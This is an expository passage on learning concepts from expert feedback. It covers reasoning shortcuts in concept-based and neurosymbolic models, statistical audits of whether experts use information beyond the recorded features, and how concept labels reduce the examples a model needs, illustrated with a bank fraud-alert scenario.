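If people adjust their standards as they go, the order of the cases could also affect their answers. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this for people who correct a model's explanations. The 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

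In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 images, and the box was correctly placed on 60 per cent of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed constant for a third. People's corrections were about equally accurate in all three groups, at 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. The order of the errors had its clearest effect when the box was wrong on a difficult image. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the wrong box by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. The second experiment varied the model's accuracy between two sessions, with a pretended update in between, and showed no effect on people's agreement with the model.

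Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects do not seriously hinder this kind of correction. That seems right for tasks like theirs, since a face has a definite position whatever image came before it. But "unusual" depends on a comparison, and an analyst who has just seen ten extreme payments may find the eleventh ordinary. Pesenti and colleagues leave explanations in terms of concepts to future work.

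### Asking which features belong to the concept

The evidence so far suggests asking experts easier questions than "why" and "where is the cut-off". One option is to ask them to mark cases, as Balayan and colleagues did with fraud analysts, and another is to write the definition in ordinary language as a prompt for a language model. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) instead ask the expert which features belong to the concept. They designed the method for tables with hundreds of columns of counts, such as how often each diagnosis or drug appears in a patient's record. Deciding whether the drug lorazepam has to do with anxiety is much quicker than reading a whole record to decide whether the patient has anxiety.

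They define a concept *c* as follows:

*c* = 1 if *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ 1, and *c* = 0 otherwise

Here *x*₁ is the number of times the first code appears in the record, and *a*₁ is 1 if that code belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept therefore applies if any code on its list appears in the record. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome by adding up a weight for each concept that applies and converting the total into a probability.

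*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, which describes a variant of the method, gives an example from a session with a psychiatrist. The task was to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of their first antidepressant. The final list for "anxiety" had two diagnoses (generalized anxiety and unspecified anxiety) and three drugs (lorazepam, clonazepam and alprazolam). The list for "insomnia" had one diagnosis and the drug trazodone. Suppose a patient has two lorazepam prescriptions and nothing else from either list. The sum for anxiety is 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, so anxiety applies, and the sum for insomnia is 0, so insomnia doesn't. The weight for anxiety was 0.589, which multiplies the odds of an antipsychotic by about 1.8. Adding a trazodone prescription would raise only the insomnia sum.

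Lage and Doshi-Velez build the lists like this:

1. The expert names the concepts and gives one feature for each, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety.
2. For every feature not yet tried, the program works out how accurate the outcome predictions would be if that feature joined the list, and keeps the best 5 per cent.
3. Among these, it picks the feature that the expert seems most likely to accept. It estimates this from how often the feature occurs in the same records as features the expert has already accepted or rejected.
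4. The expert accepts or rejects the proposal. After an acceptance, the program adds the feature and refits the outcome predictor.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, the program moves on to the next concept.

The second step alone would propose any feature that helps predict the outcome. For example, adding "other insomnia" might make the anxiety concept more predictive, but it would no longer be a concept of anxiety, so the expert can reject that feature. The third step alone would tend to collect near-synonyms of the first feature and miss separate groups of features that belong to the same concept.

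### What the tests measured

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on 7,496 restaurants, described by the words in their reviews, and 9,802 patients with depression. They defined each concept themselves as a list of features, and a psychiatrist advised them on the concepts for the patient data. A simulated expert accepted every proposed feature that was on the concept's list. They mainly compared the method with a separate classifier for each concept, trained on cases that the simulated expert had labelled, and with a topic model. The topic model groups features that tend to occur together, and the expert steers it by approving typical words. The table gives the share of correct answers after ten proposals per concept. Guessing would score 0.5 on the outcomes.

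| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: outcome | Patients: concepts | Patients: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges features | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Expert labels cases | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Topic model | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Random forest without concepts | – | 0.935 | – | 0.670 |

Judging features recovered the concepts best in both datasets, but its predictions of restaurant ratings were far less accurate than those of an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no concepts.

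The method's advantage on concepts is partly due to the test's design, since the true concepts were lists of features and only this method outputs such a list under the expert's direct control. Labels on cases might well work better for concepts that depend on combinations of features, or on something an expert sees in a record as a whole. The simulation also did not include the hesitation and changes of mind that the dermoscopists showed.

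Lage and Doshi-Velez compared their method with adding features at random from the correct lists, which was meant to imitate an expert writing the definition by hand. For restaurants, random selection never matched the accuracy of their method, however many features they added. They infer that some words belong to a concept but make predictions worse, and that their method avoids these words. The finished list may therefore cover only the part of the expert's concept that helps predict ratings.

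The session with the psychiatrist is the only test here with a real expert, and it covered only three concepts. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous". The hard ones were about features that clearly went along with a concept but might not be part of it, such as group psychotherapy for the concept of anxiety and type II diabetes for the concept of being overweight.

### Clinicians' concepts with cut-offs

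*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) adapted the approach to explain an existing model's predictions. The method, CLEF, starts from one patient and samples 1,000 others, giving more weight to those who resemble the patient. It then builds up the concepts by proposing features, as before, but favours features that help reproduce the existing model's predictions. Finally, it fits a small decision tree or a logistic regression on the concepts. The result can also show what would have changed the prediction. For one patient, the tree predicted a high risk of death because of hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats), but a low risk without the dyslipidemia.

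The data came from 34,212 patients who had taken a treadmill test, of whom 11.5 per cent died within ten years. Al-Mallah compiled the features for five concepts. Many of the features had cut-offs, such as a body mass index above 30 or LDL cholesterol above 160. CLEF assigned the concepts with 98 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for classifiers trained on labelled cases. But the feedback was again simulated, and the lists were short. "Hypertension" has seven features, one of which the clinician supplies at the start, so seven proposals are enough to find the other six. The 98 per cent mostly shows that CLEF can recover a list a clinician has already written.

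Elshawi and Al-Mallah also planted an error in the data that made diabetes appear to lower the risk of death, and asked postgraduate students to spot it. All 25 who gave valid answers found it with CLEF's display, compared with 80 per cent for a baseline display. This suggests that readable concepts can help people notice a fault, though they didn't test whether clinicians accept these definitions.

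### From a loose concept to a threshold rule

Anyone can read a written list, dispute an item and get the same answer twice, whereas some of the dermoscopists were inconsistent. But the list gets this consistency by fixing an answer for cases on which experts hesitate, and some of those answers are odd. CLEF counts a concept as present if any one of its features is. Its "fitness" concept has two features, a high exercise capacity and a peak systolic blood pressure above 200, so a patient who could barely walk on the treadmill would count as fit if their blood pressure rose above 200. A body mass index above 30 is on the list for dyslipidemia, so an obese patient with normal blood fats would count as having it.

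The psychiatrist's list for "overweight" has a similar problem. It includes diabetes, a diabetes drug and glucose tests, so a slim patient with diabetes would count as overweight. An expert who saw such a patient's case could point out the mistake at once, but experts aren't shown any cases in this method. Asking the expert about a few borderline cases at the end of the session would take little effort and would help check the finished list.

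The rule also ignores degree. One lorazepam prescription counts the same as fifty, and a body mass index of 30.1 is treated like one of 45 but not like one of 29.9. The variant with the psychiatrist can raise the threshold above 1, but the program chooses the threshold that best predicts the outcome, so the expert doesn't decide how much is enough. Features also can't count against a concept, because they are either on the list or off it. A doctor who knows that a patient takes clonazepam for seizures would discount it as a sign of anxiety, but the rule can't.

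"Unusual behaviour" poses a further difficulty because the rule doesn't specify a reference class. A lorazepam prescription can go on the anxiety list for every patient, but £890 is an unusual amount only for some customers. An engineer would have to build columns such as "more than ten times this customer's median payment" or "first payment from this country in a year" before an analyst could accept or reject anything. Those columns would already fix whom to compare the customer with and over what period, so the analyst could only choose among them.

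## Why features and outcomes do not reveal the concept

Training a model on a bank's fraud labels doesn't guarantee that it learns what the bank's analysts mean by "unusual behaviour". If the analysts use this concept to reach their verdicts, a model could learn it by learning to match those verdicts. But many different concepts can lead to the same verdicts, so the model can learn a wrong one without making a single mistake in training. The analysts may also have used information that the input features don't contain.

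### Counting the concepts that fit

Suppose a bank's system raises an alert if the amount is unusual or the place is unusual. The bank builds this rule into a model, but leaves the model to work out from past payments and alerts what "unusual amount" and "unusual place" mean. Every payment belongs to one of four true combinations: neither is unusual, only the amount is, only the place is, or both are. The model assigns each true combination to one of four predicted combinations, which may or may not be the right one. To get every alert right, it has these options:

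- It must predict "neither" when neither is unusual, because every other prediction raises an alert. That leaves 1 option.
- For each of the other three combinations, it can predict any of the three that raise an alert. That leaves 3 options each time.

So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 256 possible assignments give perfect alerts. Only one of them is the intended one, or two if the model may swap the names of the two concepts. Another of the 27 predicts "only the place" for every alert. An analyst who saw that explanation for an £890 payment in the customer's home town would investigate the place instead of the amount, although the alert was correct. More payments of the same kinds wouldn't help identify the intended assignment, because all 27 agree on every alert.

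Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introductory survey, defines it as an unintended remapping of the true concepts that still gives the best possible outcomes. The term comes from neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a logical rule maps them to conclusions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. In the alert example, swapping amount and place does not change the result of "or", so the model can exchange them.

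The number of assignments that fit the outcomes depends heavily on which inputs each part of the model receives. If one part classifies the amount from the amount column alone, and another classifies the place from the place column alone, only the intended assignment fits. A payment with nothing unusual must not raise an alert, so the model has to classify its amount and its place as usual. A payment with only an unusual amount must raise an alert, and the model already classifies its place as usual, so it has to classify the amount as unusual. The same argument works for the place. But the data must include payments with only one unusual element. If unusual amounts had always come with unusual places, three assignments would fit. An engineer also can't isolate "unusual behaviour" in this way, because it doesn't belong to any one column.

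### When the model also has to learn the rule

Usually nobody can write down the rule that leads from "unusual behaviour" to fraud, so the model has to learn the rule along with the concept. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, work out what can go wrong then. They divide a model into a concept predictor, which estimates the concepts from the input features, and an outcome predictor, which computes the outcome from those concepts. (Their own names for the two parts are "concept extractor" and "inference layer".)

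Let *g* be the true concepts of a case, α(*g*) the concepts the model predicts for it, β the outcome predictor and β\* the correct rule. The model fits the training data perfectly if β(α(*g*)) = β\*(*g*) for every *g* in that data.

Since the model receives no names for its concepts, requiring α(*g*) = *g* would be too strict. Bortolotti and colleagues instead ask for "intended semantics". Each learned concept must match exactly one true concept, but the concepts may be in a different order and their values may have different names, such as 1 for "usual" and 0 for "unusual". The outcome predictor must undo those changes and apply the correct rule. A model that fits the data perfectly but doesn't meet this standard has taken a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

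For models that always give a definite answer, the number of joint reasoning shortcuts is:

(number of pairs α, β with β(α(*g*)) = β\*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data) − *C*

*C* is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. The alert example has 2 ways to order the concepts and 2 ways to name the values of each, so *C* = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. To count the pairs that fit, suppose the learned rule raises an alert for *m* of the four predicted combinations. The model can then assign "neither" to any of the other 4 − *m* combinations, and each of the three remaining true combinations to any of the *m* that raise an alert. Each rule therefore has (4 − *m*) × *m*³ possible assignments. Four rules have *m* = 1, six have *m* = 2 and four have *m* = 3, so the total is 12 + 96 + 108 = 216. Subtracting the 8 intended pairs leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 when the bank supplies the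 rule.

In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and has to predict whether their sum is odd. It could learn to recognize the digits and add them. But it could also label each even digit 0 and each odd digit 1 and add the labels, which gives the right answer for every pair. If the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can also learn to subtract the second label from the first, which gives the right answer for every training pair and the wrong one for every even–odd pair.

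A small version of this task, with only a few different digits, has 63 shortcuts when the correct rule is supplied and about 111,000 when the rule is learned. The largest version counted has about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰. These figures exaggerate the difference, because many of the learned rules differ only in how they treat concept values that the model never predicts. If we count such rules as one, the totals for a learned rule fall to about 127 and 4.2 million. In the largest version, that is still 16 times as many as with the correct rule.

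### When outcomes do pin down the concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that outcomes are sometimes enough. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The inputs determine the true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the outcome.
3. The outcome predictor gains nothing by hedging. If two sets of concept values lead to different outcomes, a mixture of the two never makes it more confident than the better of them would alone.
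4. The count of joint reasoning shortcuts is zero.

Every model that fits the data as well as possible then has the intended semantics, including models that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

Undefined concepts may fail the first condition, as "suspicious" did for the two identical camper van transfers. Fraud also tends to fail the second, because some unusual payments are honest. So the theory describes a favourable case, in which the record contains everything the expert used and the concept determines the verdict. Even then, the outcomes often do not determine the concept.

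### How models behave in practice

Even if a shortcut exists in theory, training might rarely find it. To check, Bortolotti and colleagues trained up to six kinds of model on each of three tasks and measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false and missed detections.

The first task was to add two digits, which rules out shortcuts if the model reads both images in the same way. A pair of sevens must add up to 14, for example, so the model has to read each as 7. All six models recovered the digits fairly well, with concept scores from 0.80 to 0.99. On the odd-or-even task, their outcome scores were at least 0.90, but their concept scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The model that had the correct rule from the start had a concept score of only 0.43. On a third task, sorting pictures of simple objects into three classes, the three models tested scored 0.99 on outcomes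 and at most 0.25 on concepts.

The models often merged different digits into one concept, which suggests that training favours simple solutions. Even on the addition task, one model's concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when it was trained without a term that encourages the use of all available concept values, although it still scored 0.98 on outcomes. The theorem covers only models that fit the data as well as possible, and a model can fit almost as well with the wrong concepts.

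Bortolotti and colleagues then tried to repair a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and computes the outcome from them. They trained it on the odd-or-even task without any even–odd pairs and tested it on those pairs. They also gave some versions labels for the digits, examples of the correct rule, or both.

| Extra help in training | Outcome F1, familiar kinds of pair | Outcome F1, even–odd pairs |
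|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A bank that tested its model only on familiar kinds of payment would see almost no difference between the four versions. Concept labels alone weren't enough here, because a model that reads the digits correctly can still learn a rule that fails on new combinations.

On the full odd-or-even task, three methods that need no labels did not improve the concepts or the rule. They trained the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, to spread its predictions over all the concept values, or to give similar answers for altered copies of an image. The last method did reduce the merging of digits.

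Another approach is to train on several outcomes that depend on the same concepts. Suppose the bank also phones a customer whenever both the amount and the place are unusual. If the model is given both rules, it must correctly predict when both are unusual, but it still has two options for each of the payments with one unusual element. This reduces the 27 assignments to 4. But a second outcome like this has to exist, and Bortolotti and colleagues note that collecting enough different tasks with the same concepts can be hard.

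### Anchoring a concept with a few examples

Labelling every case is expensive, but a few labels may rule out most shortcuts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave a model one labelled example of each concept. This raised the concept score from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with sums of handwritten digits, and from 25 to 94 per cent on a task with coloured shapes.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, developed the idea into a method called Soft-PNet. Suppose a model sees images of a 3 and a 7 and learns only that they add up to 10. Nine pairs of digits have that sum, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and the label fits all of them equally well. Soft-PNet chooses among them like this:

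1. Before training, a program lists concept values that satisfy the rule, such as the nine pairs.
2. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of a labelled 3 and some altered copies of it becomes the prototype for "3", and likewise for the other digits. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that digit is.
3. The program scores each listed pair by multiplying the probabilities of its two digits, and gives more weight to pairs with higher scores.
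4. Training moves the network's predictions towards the weighted average of the pairs.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8, and the second image 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 2. The pair (3, 7) scores 0.30 and (8, 2) scores 0.04. If the other pairs score close to zero, (3, 7) gets about 88 per cent of the weight, and training pushes the network firmly towards classifying the first image as a 3. Identifying the digits takes both the sum and the resemblance to the labelled examples.

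Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with an older method that also searches among the values the rule allows but doesn't use labelled anchors. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Method | Correct digits | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Without anchors | 27% | 5% |
| Sum of two digits | Soft-PNet | 96% | 93% |
| Is a small Sudoku board valid? | Without anchors | 32% | 76% |
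| Is a small Sudoku board valid? | Soft-PNet | 99% | 90% |

The test sums combined an odd and an even digit, a pairing that never appeared in training, so misread digits led to wrong sums. On Sudoku, the older method classified three quarters of the boards correctly but misread most of the digits.

In Galván-López and colleagues' own tests, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's approach did about as well as Soft-PNet on Sudoku and on coloured shapes, but it classified 85 per cent of the digits correctly on the sums because some runs collapsed into shortcuts. In the Sudoku test, keeping only one candidate solution at a time cut digit accuracy to 73 per cent, while removing the anchor cut it to 90 per cent, although Galván-López and colleagues describe the anchor as the component whose removal does the most damage. The anchors seem to need a reasonable set of candidates to select from.

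It is uncertain how much of this would apply to a bank, because in all these tasks the researchers knew the correct rule and supplied it, and examples of the same concept looked alike. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's argument that anchors reduce the number of shortcuts also assumes that the network places all examples of a concept closest to the same prototype. That is reasonable for handwritten sevens, but the average of an £890 payment at night and forty £1 payments within an hour could be close to an ordinary payment. Separate prototypes for different kinds of unusual behaviour might work better, but someone would have to list the kinds.

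### Testing whether experts know more than the record

No anchor will help if the analyst relied on something outside the table. A pair of identical records with different verdicts could be a sign of that, but it could also be a slip. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test that separates useful outside information from noise:

1. Pair up cases with identical features, or features as close as possible.
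2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two judgements.
3. Count how many of the judgements now disagree with the outcomes.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the swapped judgements do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert used only the features and some random variation, it shouldn't matter which of two cases with identical features gets which judgement. The test looks for evidence against *Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*, the hypothesis that once we know the features *X*, the expert's judgement *Ŷ* carries no further information about the outcome *Y*.

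Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure and haemoglobin. The judgement was whether the doctor admitted the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of being sent home.

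In 94 of 100 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of errors, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. A swap would have added errors in five of the other pairs and removed them in one. Chance gives a result at least that good about 6 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. With 1,000 pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed them in two, and none of the 1,000 shuffled datasets did as well as the doctors. The doctors were using something that the nine features don't contain. One possibility is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

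Even so, the doctors were correct less often than a simple rule based on the score would have been. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, although only about 42 per cent turned out to need it, and 55 per cent of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent of patients, and would have caught 98 per cent of those who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent. An expert can have useful information and still combine it poorly with other information. A bank therefore can't find out whether its analysts have information a model lacks by comparing their accuracy with the model's.

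### How much the extra information is worth

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to these patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* and found that 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups with identical features, most with only a handful of members. Because these groups were so small, they looked instead for groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully tell patients apart. Formally, for every model *f* of that type, the covariance of *f*(*X*) and *Y* within the group must be close to zero.

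Seven groups were enough for decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcomes. But adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error on another 724 patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. The decisions may contain real extra information that improves predictions only slightly on average.

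The relaxed test also has a different meaning, because an expert can pass it by using the same features better than the chosen models do. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give an example with 500 chest X-rays. On 148 of them, all eight leading algorithms reported a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 per cent of the healthy patients in this group, while still recognising 84 per cent of the sick ones. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they can't have used outside information about the patients. They must have read the images differently from the algorithms. (The "true" diagnoses came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may be habits that radiologists share.)

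### What a result says about one concept

A positive result on the original test shows that the experts' verdicts contain relevant information from outside the features, but not that this information entered through a particular concept. An analyst might derive "unusual behaviour" entirely from the table and then block a card because of a phone call. To learn about the concept, the bank would have to test the analyst's marks for "unusual behaviour" instead of her verdicts. Even then, a positive result would only mean that the marks depend partly on something unrecorded. A model might still reproduce most of them from the table, and a new column might let it reproduce the rest.

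The result also depends on what counts as a feature. Alur and colleagues used the score's coarse categories, which put haemoglobin on a six-point scale, so a doctor who looked at the exact reading could seem to have outside information. They report similar results with other definitions of the features. Almost no two payments are identical, so the bank would have to pair similar ones, and an analyst who noticed the small differences could also seem to have outside information.

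The test also assumes that the judgement doesn't affect the outcome, but a customer can't dispute a payment that the bank has blocked. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of advisers at an American university, because advice is supposed to change how students do. They found five kinds of advice that were related to students' later results even after accounting for the recorded features. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances, so they plausibly used information outside those features. But Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that advisers chose the right students for each kind of advice. The bank could avoid the problem by having analysts judge payments without being able to block them.

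A negative result is harder to interpret. There may be too few pairs, as with the first 100 patients, or the analyst may be using unrecorded information unrelated to fraud. If she calls behaviour unusual whenever a customer sounds nervous, and nervous customers are no more likely to be victims of fraud, the test will find nothing even though her marks can't be computed from the table. The bank could check for this by using a second analyst's marks as the outcome. If swapping the first analyst's marks between identical payments makes the two analysts agree less, both are responding to something outside the table. If agreement doesn't fall, one analyst may still be using information that the other doesn't have.

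## How much easier learning becomes when the concept is marked

Suppose a bank has tested its analysts' marks for "unusual behaviour" and found no sign that they depend on anything outside the table. Collecting more marks can still make learning much easier, even if the concept *C* is a function of the features *X*, so that *C* = *g*(*X*). In that case, anyone who knows *X* and *g* can work out *C* without a mark, and the mark adds no information about the outcome *Y*, which is written in information theory as *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) = 0.

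The marks help because the learner doesn't know *g*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a general form of this puzzle. In standard information theory, applying a fixed procedure to data can't add information, but the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman skill from only the rules of the game and a simple training procedure, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing. The paper instead measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and processing the data can increase that amount. An analyst who marks a payment has already done some of the processing, so the learner may need fewer examples and less searching.

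### Fewer examples and less searching

We can think of training as elimination. The learner starts with a list of candidate formulas, each of which computes a concept and a verdict, and drops any that disagree with an example. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, prove that this many examples are enough:

examples needed = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *I*

*N* is the number of candidates, and δ is the accepted risk of ending up with a bad one. *I* is −ln(*a*), where *a* is the largest share of cases on which any bad candidate agrees with the right formula.

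Suppose there are a million candidates, the bank accepts a 5 per cent risk, and a candidate is bad if more than 1 per cent of its verdicts are wrong. With outcome labels alone, a bad candidate can agree with the right formula on almost 99 per cent of payments, so *I* is about 0.01 and the bank needs about 1,670 payments. If analysts also mark the concept, and no bad candidate gets both the concept and the verdict right on more than 80 per cent of payments, *I* rises to 0.22 and 76 payments are enough. But if a bad candidate gets the concept right and only the verdict wrong, the marks don't help to eliminate it.

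Even with enough examples to identify the right formula, a learner may be unable to find it. Suppose the verdict depends on whether an odd number of 20 secret columns contain a 1. A formula that uses only 19 of them can do no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is nearly right. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks (2022)* proves that, on a task of this kind, the number of training updates grows exponentially with the number of columns if the network is trained only on verdicts, but polynomially if it is also given intermediate results. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning (2017)* traces a similar failure to the training signal, which shrinks exponentially as the number of parts in the task grows.

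Such tasks are extreme cases. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards? (2026)*, a model can learn some multi-step tasks from outcomes alone, for example when each correct step already improves the chance of a correct answer. Fraud detection is probably closer to these tasks, since even a rough idea of unusual behaviour should help to catch some frauds.

### Three shapes in a picture

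Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, used an artificial task to test how marking a concept affects learning. They were interested in Bengio's hypothesis that people learn abstract concepts from one another because they would rarely discover them alone. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels, divided into 64 blocks. Three of the blocks each contain a pentomino, a shape made of five squares, in one of four orientations and two sizes. The learner has to decide whether all three shapes are the same.

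Gülçehre and Bengio's network has two parts. The first processes one block at a time and has eleven outputs, for ten shapes and "empty". The second receives the outputs for all the blocks and computes the verdict. In one version, they trained the first part to identify the shape in every block and then trained the second part on the verdicts. In another, they trained both parts together on the verdicts alone.

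The first draft, *Knowledge Matters (2013)*, reported that the network with shape labels learned the task perfectly and that every other method tested did no better than chance. The published results are less extreme. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 48.6 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
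| Ordinary neural network | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Two-part network, verdicts only | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Larger two-part network, verdicts only | – | – | 6.7 |
| Two-part network with shape labels | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

With 40,000 images, the two-part network without shape labels got every training verdict right but more than a third of the new ones wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio trained a similar network on over a million fresh images, and it still had an error rate of 27.5 per cent.

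Another test suggests that the search was part of the difficulty. They trained the network with shape labels for a single pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39 per cent of new images wrong. They then continued with verdicts alone, and by the 18th pass it made no errors. The same network did not achieve this from a random start, so verdicts could guide it to a good solution only from a suitable starting point. The single pass did supply a lot of information, though, because each image came with 64 block labels, or about 2.6 million in total, compared with 40,000 verdicts.

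### Solving it without the labels

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task without shape labels, using an ordinary network with 98.5 per cent fewer parameters than the earlier network. They changed the training by using batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale, along with a newer optimiser, a different activation function and better starting weights. With 486,000 training images, the network made no errors on the images they had held back. With 80,000, it had an error rate of 1 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for Gülçehre and Bengio's best network without shape labels.

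The original claim that generic learners can't do better than chance was true of the training methods of 2013 but no longer holds. Labels still make the task easier. With the older methods and 80,000 images, the network with shape labels had an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the newer network's rate without them. On this task, better training methods and more images could largely replace the labels, so a model's failure to learn from outcomes isn't good evidence that it needs concept labels.

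Ramapuram and Webb then posed a harder task, All-Pairs. In the "4-4" version, an image contains eight symbols of four possible kinds, and the answer is yes if the symbols can be divided into four matching pairs. After up to 100 million training images, the well-known image networks they tried averaged between 51 and 80 per cent correct. A network designed to compare pairs of objects averaged 87 per cent, and a human expert scored 99 per cent.

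Ramapuram and Webb's network, TypeNet, scored 100 per cent. It measures how strongly each place in the image resembles each of a set of learned types, then adds up the results over the image. They designed it after checking that a simple network could easily solve the task from a count of the symbols. They gave TypeNet no symbol labels, but they built its structure around their knowledge that counting symbols would help. In 2018 they knew of no method that fully solved the 7-7 version.

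### Checking the parts of a system

A bank or a carmaker also has to show that a trained system works. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) considers how many examples that takes if failures must be extremely rare. If a system fails once in a million cases, testers need about a million cases to see one failure. They need fewer if they know that a failure requires several things to go wrong together. For example, a self-driving car may hit a vehicle only if the camera misses it, the radar misses it, and it is directly ahead.

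If the events *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ were independent, the probability of all three would be the product of their probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require only approximate independence, which means that earlier events make the next one at most *c* times as likely:

*P*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) ≤ *c* × *P*(*z*₂)

For three events, the probability that all of them happen is then at most *c*³ × *P*(*z*₁) × *P*(*z*₂) × *P*(*z*₃). If each has a probability of one in a million and *c* is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the events occurs are enough to establish the three probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system directly to that standard would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

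How useful the bound is depends on the value of *c*. Suppose a bank has one detector for unusual amounts and another for unusual places, and each misses one fraud in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same fraud one time in a million. But a thief who copies the customer's habits can get past both. If the second detector fails half the time when the first does, *c* is 500 and one fraud in 2,000 gets past both, so adding the second detector only halves the misses.

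Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails when all its parts work. Their example of an exception is a car tyre suddenly exploding. The assumption fits fraud detection badly, because a detector that recognised unusual behaviour perfectly would still miss scam payments that look ordinary.

### When one step follows another

Marking the intermediate steps can save far more examples when the final answer takes many steps to reach. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study a rule that reads a string of digits, adds one digit, and repeats this on the longer string for *T* steps. The learner must predict the last digit. Its training examples show either only the last digit or every step.

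They prove that if it sees every step, the number of examples needed is at most

(*c*/ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the accepted error rate, δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, and *c* is a constant that depends on the family of possible rules. *T* does not appear, so a chain of 1,000 steps needs no more examples than a chain of ten. The family must have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many cases its rules can label in every possible way. If the learner sees only the last digits, how the number of examples needed grows with *T* depends on the family. Hanneke and colleagues construct a family for essentially any natural pattern of growth between no growth and growth in proportion to *T*.

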